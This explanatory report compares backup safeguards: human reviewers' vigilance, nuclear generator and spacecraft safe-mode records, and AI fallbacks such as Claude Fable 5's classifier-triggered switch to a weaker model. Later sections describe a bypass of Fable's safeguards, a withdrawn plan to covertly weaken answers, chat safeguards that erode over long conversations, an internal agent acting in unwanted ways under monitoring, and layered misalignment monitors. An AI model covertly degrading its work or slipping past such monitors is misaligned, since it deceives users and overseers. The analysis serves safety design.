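Supervising an agent can also narrow what a person notices. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped avoid more of the traps, but the people focused on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the manipulation around it. A reviewer who sees only the agent's work may therefore miss some of the same things the agent misses. In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter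 to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### Why rare problems are easy to miss

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on vigilance showing that people detect a smaller share of problems when problems are rare and the watch is long. Tiredness and boredom are part of the reason, but even a reviewer who never tires would miss a larger share under these conditions.

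Signal detection theory, a standard way to describe such decisions, explains why. Suppose that each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger. Harmless commands score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2, and both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any command that scores above a threshold. If p is the share of commands that are dangerous, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes overall is

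threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

As dangerous commands become rarer, the threshold rises, because nearly every alarming impression now comes from a harmless command.

| Share of commands that are dangerous | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | almost none |

The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones in every row. Real people do not follow the formula exactly, but it shows that a good score on a test where half the commands are dangerous is a poor guide to performance when one in a thousand is. The formula also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold when 1 in 100 commands is dangerous is the same as when half are dangerous and both errors are equally bad. An employer who complains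 about every false alarm is therefore in effect encouraging reviewers to miss dangerous commands.

A better primary defence makes this problem worse for anyone who checks what it has approved. If 1 in 100 commands is dangerous and the monitor blocks 90% of the dangerous ones, only about 1 in 1,000 approved commands is dangerous. Escalation with a good trigger has the opposite effect, because dangerous commands are more common among the escalated cases than in the original stream. Reviewers benefit only if they know this, and Yan's participants had little chance to learn it.

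The time that checking takes gives a reviewer another reason to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a case where checking every relevant line of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours. Full checking saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27/600). The experiment used an AI model as the reviewer, so it is not evidence about people. The model checked more when it was told that errors were common. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so its extra misses came from looking less often. If people behave similarly, teaching them to recognise errors would help less than giving them a reason to look.

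### Feedback, practice and planted test cases

Experiencing failure seems to make people more careful, at least for a while. In the Python experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tools.

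The effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, if one uneventful task makes people relax, a yearly drill will do little to keep them vigilant from day to day.

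Seven of Casner's pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar faults. Bainbridge had already argued that training should teach general strategies for solving problems, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for doctors, with scheduled work without AI and separate records of how well they perform with and without it. Neither Bainbridge nor van de Sande and colleagues report testing these proposals.

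Another remedy is to plant test cases in ordinary work. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In the signal detection example, suppose one of 1,000 commands is really dangerous and the operator adds 50 planted ones. If the reviewer cannot tell them apart and adjusts the threshold accordingly, the chance of catching the real one rises from less than 1% to about 31%. However, the reviewer must spend time on 50 extra commands and raises about six false alarms.

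Bainbridge warned against a version of this idea, artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would distrust the computer and might then do all the work themselves. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Telling reviewers immediately after their decision that a case was planted might avoid this distrust, since they would know that the agent had not made the mistake. The planted cases must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise only tests.

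Planted cases are already useful for measurement. Anthropic used them to test its permission prompts and found a weakness that the 97% approval rate could not reveal. But it did not test whether planting cases regularly would make people catch more. The Python experiment comes closest to testing this, but its participants faced defects in two thirds of their tasks, a far higher rate than any company would want to plant.

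### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments probably make people look more alert than they would be at work. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request after every 30 to 45 seconds of normal driving, so the requests can't have surprised them much. Casner's pilots knew that researchers were grading them. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, and people had reason to refuse more than a third of the actions. None of these experiments tested a reviewer who receives an alert at four in the morning after seeing nothing wrong for three months.

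Other features of the experiments could make people perform worse than they would in real life. Nobody loses real files or money in a simulation, so people may take less care than they would with their own. Casner's pilots had to manage without the help a colleague would normally give, at an airport most had never flown to. The colonoscopy studies avoid these problems because they followed real patients over months, but the researchers had much less control over what else changed.

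A company could get closer to real conditions by testing its own reviewers without notice, during ordinary shifts and at the hours when the fallback has the fewest staff. It would need to record how quickly each reviewer answered and whether they made the right decision before the agent did something irreversible.

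## Service records of emergency generators and spacecraft safe modes

For decades, engineers have counted the times emergency generators and spacecraft safe modes were needed in service. When a nuclear plant loses power from the grid, diesel generators must run the pumps and other equipment that keep the reactor safe. When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it enters a safe mode and waits for instructions from Earth. Both fallbacks usually work, and the generator records are detailed enough to show which failures an ordinary test misses.

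### Generators that were out for maintenance

Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993*, studied generators at US nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They counted a demand only if the voltage had dropped and the generator had to supply the plant's safety equipment. The plants with the most complete reporting, about 60% of the total, had 181 such demands in seven years. The researchers added 682 long tests, which plants carry out about every 18 months. These test the whole sequence of starting automatically, powering the equipment in the right order and continuing to run.

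Grant and colleagues estimated from 50 failures in these demands and tests that a generator would fail to supply power for a full eight hours on 6.9% of demands, or 4.4% if the crew can get some failed generators working again.

About 70% of that 4.4% came from maintenance, meaning that the generator was already out of service for repair or routine work when the plant needed it. This happened in 3 of 112 demands at reactors that were not shut down. The technical basis for the regulator's rule on total power loss assumed that maintenance would make a generator unavailable 0.7% of the time, but the measured figure was about 3%. With only three cases, the 90% interval is wide, from about 1% to 6%, but even its lower end is above the assumed value. At reactors that were shut down, the generator was out for maintenance in 8 of 83 demands. The main estimate leaves these out.

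Tests could not have revealed this problem, because a plant is unlikely to test a generator while mechanics are working on it. In other respects, generators performed about as well in the long tests as in real demands. They failed to start in 17 of 1,364 attempts during tests (1.2%) and in 2 of 181 real demands (1.1%).

Whether plants met their reliability targets depended heavily on whether maintenance counted.

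| Reliability target | Plants with this target | Met it, ignoring maintenance | Met it, counting maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| 97.5% | 19 | 18 | 0 |

For the plants with the stricter target, average reliability was 98.5% excluding maintenance downtime and 95.4% including it. An AI company would also be leaving out downtime if it reported only how well its backup monitor performs while switched on. If each fortnightly update takes the backup offline for four hours, it is unavailable 1.2% of the time, in addition to any errors it makes while running.

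Crews also had trouble with generators that failed during real demands. Some stopped because switches meant to protect the engine from dangerous temperatures or pressures intermittently shut it down. In about half of the failures involving instruments and controls, the crew never found a cause and restarted the engine. One search left the equipment that depended on the generator without power for two and a half hours. Repair is therefore unreliable, although the evidence on recovery in this study comes from only five failures.

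### Faults that take an hour to appear

Plants also test their generators every month, but Grant and colleagues did not use those results to estimate reliability. The monthly tests were short and did not exercise the automatic start circuits or the sequencer, the device that connects equipment to the generator in the right order. The tests done every 18 months included a 24-hour run.

Generators stopped 27 times during these long runs, and 16 of the stops came after the first half hour. Many involved leaks or loose parts, typically because someone had reassembled a component wrongly or vibration had worn it out. Many of these faults appeared only after the engine had run for more than an hour, so a short monthly test could miss them, which counts as incomplete coverage in the hidden-fault formula.

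The generators' failure rate was highest in the first half hour, at about 2.5% per hour. It then fell to about 0.2% per hour until the fourteenth hour and was lower still after that. But the middle period was so much longer than the first half hour that it had more failures in total. Even the long test did not fully reproduce an emergency, because the generator ran connected to the grid instead of supplying the plant alone.

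An AI developer could similarly test a backup monitor by giving it a full day's traffic. The test might reveal that the monitor's memory fills up, that it reaches its usage limit by the afternoon, or that its verdicts get worse as sessions get longer.

Later studies by Idaho National Laboratory found that tests predicted real performance well. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) compared the number of failures in real demands from 2003 to 2022 with the number expected from industry averages. Those averages come mostly from tests, which account for over 95% of the recorded demands.

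| Task | Amount of real use | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 597 starts | 1.3 | 0 |
| Taking the load and running for the first hour | 347 demands | 1.1 | 1 |
| Running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The generators did slightly better than expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier edition, *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Schroeder, 2014), also found that results from real demands were consistent with the averages. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on tests, but the comparison counts only failures to start or run, not generators that were out for maintenance. It also leaves out the sequencer, one of the parts that the monthly tests skipped in the 1990s.

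Even with no failures in 597 real starts, the probability that an emergency generator fails to start could still be as high as about 0.5%, the 95% upper limit. Those starts came from about 230 generators over twenty years, or roughly one per generator every eight years. Including tests, plants now start each generator about 16 times a year.

Long records can also show that a fallback is getting worse. Schroeder found that generators had become less reliable over the previous ten years, mainly because more were failing after the first hour. The trend later reversed. Ma reports 17 such failures in about 7,900 hours of running in 2013 and 5 in about 7,300 hours in 2022. An operator who recorded only whether the engine started would have missed both changes.

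Maintenance now takes a generator out of service about 1.5% of the time, half the earlier figure. Adding Ma's industry average probabilities of failing to start, take the load or keep running gives a total failure probability of about 2.9% for an eight-hour demand, so maintenance still accounts for about half. That total is not directly comparable with the 1996 estimate, which covered more equipment. Recovery remains rare, and operators recovered only one in 15 failed generators. The median repair time is about 15 hours, but this comes from unplanned outages in general because repair times from real emergencies are not available.

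### Why several generators are much better than one

Ma (2025), in *System Study*, estimates how often the whole emergency power system would fail at 93 US reactors. On average, the system would fail to start on about 0.06% of demands and fail to provide power for 24 hours on about 0.18%. These figures come from a model that uses data on individual components, because there are too few failures of whole systems to measure the rates directly.

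The system is much more reliable than a single generator because reactors have several power sources and, in effect, need only one to work. Based on the same industry averages, one generator has about a 4.7% chance of failing to provide power for 24 hours. If generators failed independently, the chance of all of them failing would be the product of their individual failure probabilities.

| Generators, of which one must work | Chance of failure if independent | Chance of failure in Ma's model |
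|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.22% | 0.30% |
| Three | 0.011% | 0.13% |
| Four or more | 0.0005% or less | 0.045% |

Adding a second generator cuts the risk of system failure by a factor of about sixteen. A third cuts the remaining risk by only half or slightly more, though it would cut it by a factor of about twenty if the generators failed independently. The model includes events that disable several generators together (the risk that the beta factor describes) and equipment that generators may share, such as cooling and electrical circuits. The comparison is approximate because reactors in the three groups also differ in other ways.

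Switching between similar generators is a failover. A design fault they share can still disable them all, just as one bad update can disable every server that runs a backup monitor.

The nuclear industry studies common-cause failures separately because they matter so much. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) reviewed those affecting emergency generators from 1980 to 2000 to understand why they happened and how plants might prevent them. Grant and colleagues found four common-cause failures in their data, all during long tests and none during a real demand. One occurred while operators were returning the generators to standby after a successful run. Grant and colleagues also created a separate category for failures in which the event that created the demand also disabled the generator.

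Ma's model is meant to represent only the mechanical part of the system, so it leaves out human error and recovery events. It does not account for operators restarting a failed engine or making mistakes during the emergency, though the component data still include generator failures caused by maintenance mistakes. For an AI fallback that relies on a person, a calculation like this would omit one of the weakest steps.

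### How often spacecraft recover from safe mode

A spacecraft in safe mode switches off everything it does not need, keeps its batteries charged and its temperature stable, and stays ready to receive commands. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses a database that Imken and colleagues had published a year earlier. The database covers 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989.

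By one estimate, a spacecraft entered safe mode every 245 days on average and took about 56 hours to return to normal operation. Nearly three quarters of recoveries took 72 hours or less, while about 5% formed a separate cluster at around nine days. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter took about that long to recover in February 2018. According to NASA's *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Mission Status Report* (2018), it entered safe mode on 15 February after sensing an unexpectedly low battery voltage. The team brought it out on 23 February and planned to restore full service over the following days.

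Pujari and colleagues do not report how often the spacecraft recovered, but their counts imply a minimum. A spacecraft that never leaves safe mode cannot enter it again, so at most one entry for each of the 21 spacecraft can have ended in its loss. At least 219 of the 240 entries (91%) therefore ended in recovery. The true share is probably higher, since some of the spacecraft were still active at the time of the analysis.

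The recovery times are less certain than the number of safe-mode entries. Nearly every mission had at least one event with incomplete recovery data, and if those events were often the difficult ones, the 56-hour average is too low. The database also cannot include faults that should have triggered safe mode but did not.

Some spacecraft have been lost in safe mode. Surf Wiki's *Safe mode in spacecraft* lists the loss of Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 and the near loss of the solar observatory SOHO in 1998. The Japanese telescope Hitomi broke up in 2016 after its safe mode made an unwanted spin worse.

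A spacecraft can recover from safe mode and still miss observations. NASA reported that Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025 while flying past Jupiter. As designed, it switched off its scientific instruments for the rest of the flyby. Engineers restored fast communication with the craft, but it could not repeat the missed observations on that flyby.

Waiting can also endanger a mission. Some spacecraft use engines that push gently for weeks or months, and safe mode switches these engines off. *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) explains that an interruption at the wrong moment can make such a craft miss its target, depending on how much time and fuel remain. Mission planners therefore calculate a recovery margin, which *MASTO* (2026) defines as the longest outage after which the craft can still reach its destination.

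Mission planners can estimate how much time to allow for safe mode. Pujari and colleagues simulated a proposed six-year Mars orbiter mission a million times with each of three models. In 99.7% of the simulations, safe mode took up no more than 3.7% to 3.9% of the mission, depending on the model, or about 82 to 85 days. They assumed staff would contact the craft every three days, and suggested that more frequent contact could shorten the outages.

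AI developers could calculate a similar margin for each kind of task. An agent that is tidying old code can switch to read-only mode and wait all weekend for a reviewer. If it is renewing a security certificate that expires in six hours, pausing will cause an outage unless someone responds by then, so the fallback also needs to alert somebody who can finish the job.

### Why these fallbacks usually work

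Safe mode only has to keep a satellite going until people on the ground find and fix the fault. The U.S. Air Force's *Self Aid in Space* compares it to first aid, which keeps a patient alive until a doctor can help. Engineers can prepare for this one task in detail, and the ground team knows what state the satellite should be in when they contact it. A trusted model that takes over a coding agent's work has a much wider task, so a read-only mode is closer to safe mode.

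Generators also have a narrow task and a clear trigger. A drop in voltage is easy to measure, and nobody has to judge whether something has gone wrong. Low battery voltage is an equally clear signal for a spacecraft.

The other advantage of both fallbacks is that they are used regularly. Real demands on any one generator are rare, but plants start it more than once a month, which keeps the test interval in the λT/2 formula short. A typical interplanetary craft enters safe mode about every eight months, which is often enough for its team to learn from earlier recoveries. This regular use takes fuel and staff time at the plants, and the spacecraft teams lose scientific data. An AI company that wants a backup this reliable should expect trade-offs of its own.

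*Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, found that measures of reliability for generators outside nuclear plants could differ more than tenfold depending on how well owners maintained them. Even a well-maintained generator working alone had only an 80% chance of supplying power throughout a two-week grid outage, so a backup that nearly always starts may still be a poor choice for a long emergency.

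### Using service records for AI fallbacks

AI companies can copy these industries' record-keeping more easily than they can apply their failure rates. A useful log would record every demand on the backup separately from tests, and note whether the backup was available, how long it ran and what happened afterwards. It would also include the hours when the backup was offline for updates. Companies could pool these logs, as nuclear plants do, because one company may have too few demands to learn much from its own.

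Generator failure rates are useful evidence about whether an AI backup will be available, start and keep running, but not about its conditional miss rate, which is how often it misses the cases that the first defence missed. Losing the grid does not usually make electricity harder to generate, so tests on ordinary days can predict how a diesel engine will perform in an outage. A backup monitor tends to receive the hard cases.

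Failures of AI checks are also harder to count. When a plant loses power, operators know that the backup generator was needed and can see whether it started. If both monitors approve a harmful command, the company will record neither the need for the backup nor its failure unless somebody later discovers the damage. Outages of the primary monitor are easier to log, so a company should be able to measure how often the backup is available long before it can measure how accurately it judges commands.

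AI models also change too quickly to build up a long record. Generator studies can combine decades of data because the basic machine changes little. If a backup monitor faces one real demand a month and the company replaces its model every three months, each model faces only three demands. Even if it succeeds at all three, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is no higher than 63%. Older results may still help predict how a new model will perform, but in Yang's tests of two Sonnet versions, the newer one missed far more dangerous actions. The switching software and the procedures for calling a person may change less often, so it makes sense to keep separate records for them.

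Most of these records concern accidental faults, but an attacker can cause a fault on purpose to force a system into its fallback. SPARTA's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack*, guidance on protecting spacecraft, advises that safe-mode procedures should not make a craft more vulnerable and that authentication and encryption should stay on. An AI agent's safe mode needs the same protection, because if it relaxed any access controls, an attacker would have a reason to trigger it.

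## AI services that switch to a weaker model or a second safeguard

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, passes a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, when an automated check suspects misuse. This fallback runs every day, unlike an emergency generator, which may go years without being needed. Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Passing the riskiest requests to Opus 4.8 allowed Anthropic to offer the rest of the model's abilities to everyone.

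### From a flagged request to an answer

When a user asks Fable for help with a program that breaks into servers, classifiers (smaller AI systems) check the request and everything else Fable reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If a classifier flags any of this, it stops Fable from answering, and Opus receives the same request in the same conversation. A document the user didn't write can therefore cause a switch to Opus.

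According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation.

Users can turn automatic switching off. If a request is then flagged, the conversation pauses until the user rewords the request or sends it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. No third model takes over in that case, so the user has to edit the message and try again.

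Developers who build Fable into their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that no setting covers a whole account or session, so every request must include the fallback. Features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and leave it out. If several agents work together, only the one whose request was blocked moves to Opus.

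The system fails closed, so the developer's program receives a refusal if a request does not include the fallback, or if Opus is overloaded or has reached its usage limit. But the refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code could therefore treat the refusal as an ordinary answer. Weng and colleagues found a similar problem in agent systems that passed on failures as normal results.

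A classifier can also stop Fable halfway through an answer. Opus then continues from the text already sent. That text stays in the answer, so a late block can limit the harm but not undo it.

Switching to Opus does not give the system a second chance to catch dangerous requests, because Fable answers any that the classifiers miss. It adds no protection compared with refusing every flagged request. But it makes false alarms less annoying, so Anthropic can set the classifiers to flag more requests, including more harmless ones.

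### A sensitive trigger and its false alarms

The signal detection model used earlier for human reviewers shows how much this can help. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and dangerous ones 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

threshold = 2 + ¼ ln R

where R is the number of harmless requests for each dangerous one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, R is 1 and the threshold is 2. The classifier then misses 2.3% of dangerous requests and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. If an answer from Opus makes a false alarm only a tenth as costly, the best threshold falls to about 1.4. The classifier now misses only 0.5% of dangerous requests but flags 7.7% of harmless ones.

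These numbers are invented, but Anthropic made the same kind of trade-off. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and that this safety margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against people who try to get past the classifiers, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary will usually reach behaviour that was harmless anyway.

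At launch, Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. That average covers all users, but people who asked about biology had a much worse experience because almost every biology question initially triggered a switch. The day after launch, even "What is protein?" triggered one, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI.

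Most switches are probably false alarms. If 5% of sessions contain a switch and 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous, at most 1 in 500 of the switched sessions is dangerous, even if the classifiers catch every dangerous session. Nearly everyone Opus helps as a fallback would then be someone who meant no harm.

Anthropic considered this acceptable because improving the biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It has since rewritten its rules on which biology questions are allowed, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that the new version reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in tests. Fable now answers most everyday questions about symptoms or lab results, but still switches for subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

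Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and dangerous applications). The announcement does not include figures for how many such requests the old and new versions miss. Better training can reduce false alarms without causing more misses, but raising the threshold also reduces false alarms and can cause more misses, so the 85% figure alone is not enough to tell which happened.

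Charging for blocked requests is another way to discourage misuse. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before Fable had written anything. By September 2026 it charged for such blocks in biology and two other categories, to disrupt coordinated attacks. An attacker who sends many variants of a request now pays for the blocked ones, but a student whose harmless question is blocked by mistake also pays. Anthropic chose the categories where it says false alarms are least common.

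### Weakened answers that users could not see

Anthropic originally planned for Fable to give worse answers to requests that appeared to be aimed at developing leading language models, without users being able to see this. It stated the plan in the system card, a long safety document published with the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the plan as a silent switch to a less capable model, while Understanding AI describes it as subtly lowering the quality of the answers.

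Researchers objected at once. Some worried that they could no longer test the model properly or use it for research in the public interest. If a fifth of the questions in a test secretly receive weaker answers, the score doesn't accurately measure either Fable or the weaker model. Others argued that the secrecy made it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that automatically becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned".

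The day after launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Hiding a fallback keeps attackers from learning that they have triggered the classifier. But it also prevents harmless users from working around a false alarm or reporting it, and Anthropic relies on such reports to improve the classifiers. A coding agent could build on a weakened answer for hours. In Kraishan's experiments, agents detected explicit errors far more often than believable wrong values, so an open refusal would probably damage the agent's work less than a deliberately poor answer.

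Developers can lose track of a fallback even when the service makes it visible. According to Bricken and colleagues, once a conversation has moved from Fable to Opus, later answers may come directly from Opus without a marker for the switch. Developers who record only the model they requested will attribute those answers to Fable. They can avoid this mistake by saving the usage record, which lists the model behind each answer.

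### The suspension of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

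Anthropic's fallback for suspicious requests could act on one question without affecting the rest of the service. It had no equivalent for an order that distinguished between users by nationality, so it could only serve everyone or no one. A list of customers whose nationality was already confirmed would have let it keep serving those the order allowed. The government later took a similar approach with Mythos when it approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

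In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that its other models were unaffected, so customers could still use Opus 4.8. But the fallback that Bricken and colleagues describe is triggered when a classifier blocks a request, which Fable's classifiers could not do while Fable was switched off. Developers who wanted their agents to keep working needed a separate rule for when a model is unavailable.

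Such a rule creates a capacity problem. If Opus normally takes over in 5% of Fable sessions, moving every session to Opus increases this fallback traffic twentyfold. A surge like this took down Amazon's website when its caches failed. In its accounts of the suspension, Anthropic does not report how much traffic moved to Opus or whether the extra load caused delays.

### When a weaker model is a safe substitute

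The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

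Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable and that the work was routine for people who defend computer systems. The company stood to benefit from this conclusion, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could repeat the comparison.

The same result shows that switching to a weaker model removes danger only if that model cannot or will not do the dangerous part of the task. If the classifier had worked, the request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work. The user would then have received much the same answer, unless Opus's own safeguards had blocked the request.

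Switching to a weaker model hardly matters for routine searches for software flaws, because many public tools can do them. The switch matters more in biology, where Anthropic reports that Fable outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user help they could not find elsewhere. The most troubling case would be a fallback model that is weaker than Fable but still more helpful to an attacker than anything else available.

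Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for rating bypasses. One criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Developers could also apply this criterion to a fallback's answers. However, the standard becomes easier to meet as public models improve, so a fallback model could pass next year with answers that would fail today.

The right substitute also depends on the subject, as current arrangements show. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the company's latest Fable model, and on *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page that also covers the newer Opus 5.5.

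| Flagged subject | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Developing leading language models | An Opus model (stated for Fable 5 and 5.1) | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model (stated for Fable 5 and 5.1) | Blocked | Blocked |

A model that is safe enough to be the fallback in one subject may need a fallback in another. Opus 5 replaces stronger models on biology, but Opus 4.8 replaces Opus 5 on cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 of the long, novel research projects that could create serious biological risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it has a fallback for biology, which Opus 5 does not need.

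These judgements depend on what a model can achieve over a whole project, which a comparison of single answers can miss. Opus may explain one laboratory step as well as Fable but be unable to plan fifty steps and correct its mistakes along the way. Comparing single answers would then make the switch look less useful than it is. Testing Opus alone can make the switch look more useful than it is, because the user still has Fable's help with every request that the classifiers allow.

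Anthropic ran its main cybersecurity test at launch in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, so the test did not measure what a user could have achieved with both models. Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented Fable from making any progress on the tasks. This shows that the trigger worked on those tasks, which involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

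### How often the fallback runs and how well it works

Anthropic's announcements report several measurements of the trigger, including the share of sessions without a switch and the reduction in biology switches. They also report that a new cybersecurity classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a method that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways past the company's biological weapons classifiers.

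The same announcements give no comparable figures for what happens after a switch. The help page says Opus is expected to answer most legitimate requests helpfully, but does not report how often it does. The announcements also do not report how often Opus gives dangerous help on a flagged request, or how often it is too overloaded to answer.

A developer could measure helpfulness from ordinary traffic by having reviewers compare Opus's and Fable's answers to a random sample of flagged but harmless requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Harm is harder to measure this way. If 1 in 500 switched sessions is dangerous, reviewers who read 1,000 would find about two, so developers need specially written test cases, preferably long tasks with both models available.

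They would also have to repeat the measurements whenever the trigger changes. Suppose 1,000 biology requests are switched to Opus, two of them dangerous, and an update to the trigger stops 850 of the harmless ones from being switched. The dangerous share of what reaches Opus then rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. Even if Opus stays the same, its old scores may no longer describe its performance, because it is handling a different mix of requests.

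### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A service can also add a second safeguard without switching models. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond safely to people in distress and uses classifiers to block answers that go against this training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, the company acknowledged that these safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones.

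Parts of the model's safety training may weaken in a long conversation. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers in the second layer also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block the answer. OpenAI did not report whether the classifiers were also worse in long conversations, which would have meant that both layers were weakest at the same time.

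Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about despair may need protection more than someone who asks one question. Suppose the safeguards work in 99% of short conversations and 80% of long ones. If 5% of the conversations in a test are long, the safeguards work in about 98% of the test conversations. If half of the conversations involving people in danger are long, they work in only about 90% of those conversations.

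OpenAI later said that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. The share of acceptable responses in conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. Outside experts had reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses.

The 95% would be a much stronger result if it were the share of whole conversations with no unsafe reply than if it were the chance that each risky reply is safe. In the second case, a conversation with twenty risky replies would have only a 36% chance of containing no unsafe one, assuming the replies are independent. Either way, the test conversations need to be as long as the ones in which people come to harm.

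OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). ChatGPT now looks for signs of danger that develop gradually. It can also help connect a user with someone they trust, so the fallback is a person who knows the user.

Long tasks have caused similar trouble for AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. While a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The pause worked as a safe mode, and it was much easier to impose than the suspension of Fable because few people depended on the model.

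### Second-line monitors and human review

Companies also use several layers to monitor their own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The next layers are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a response by people.

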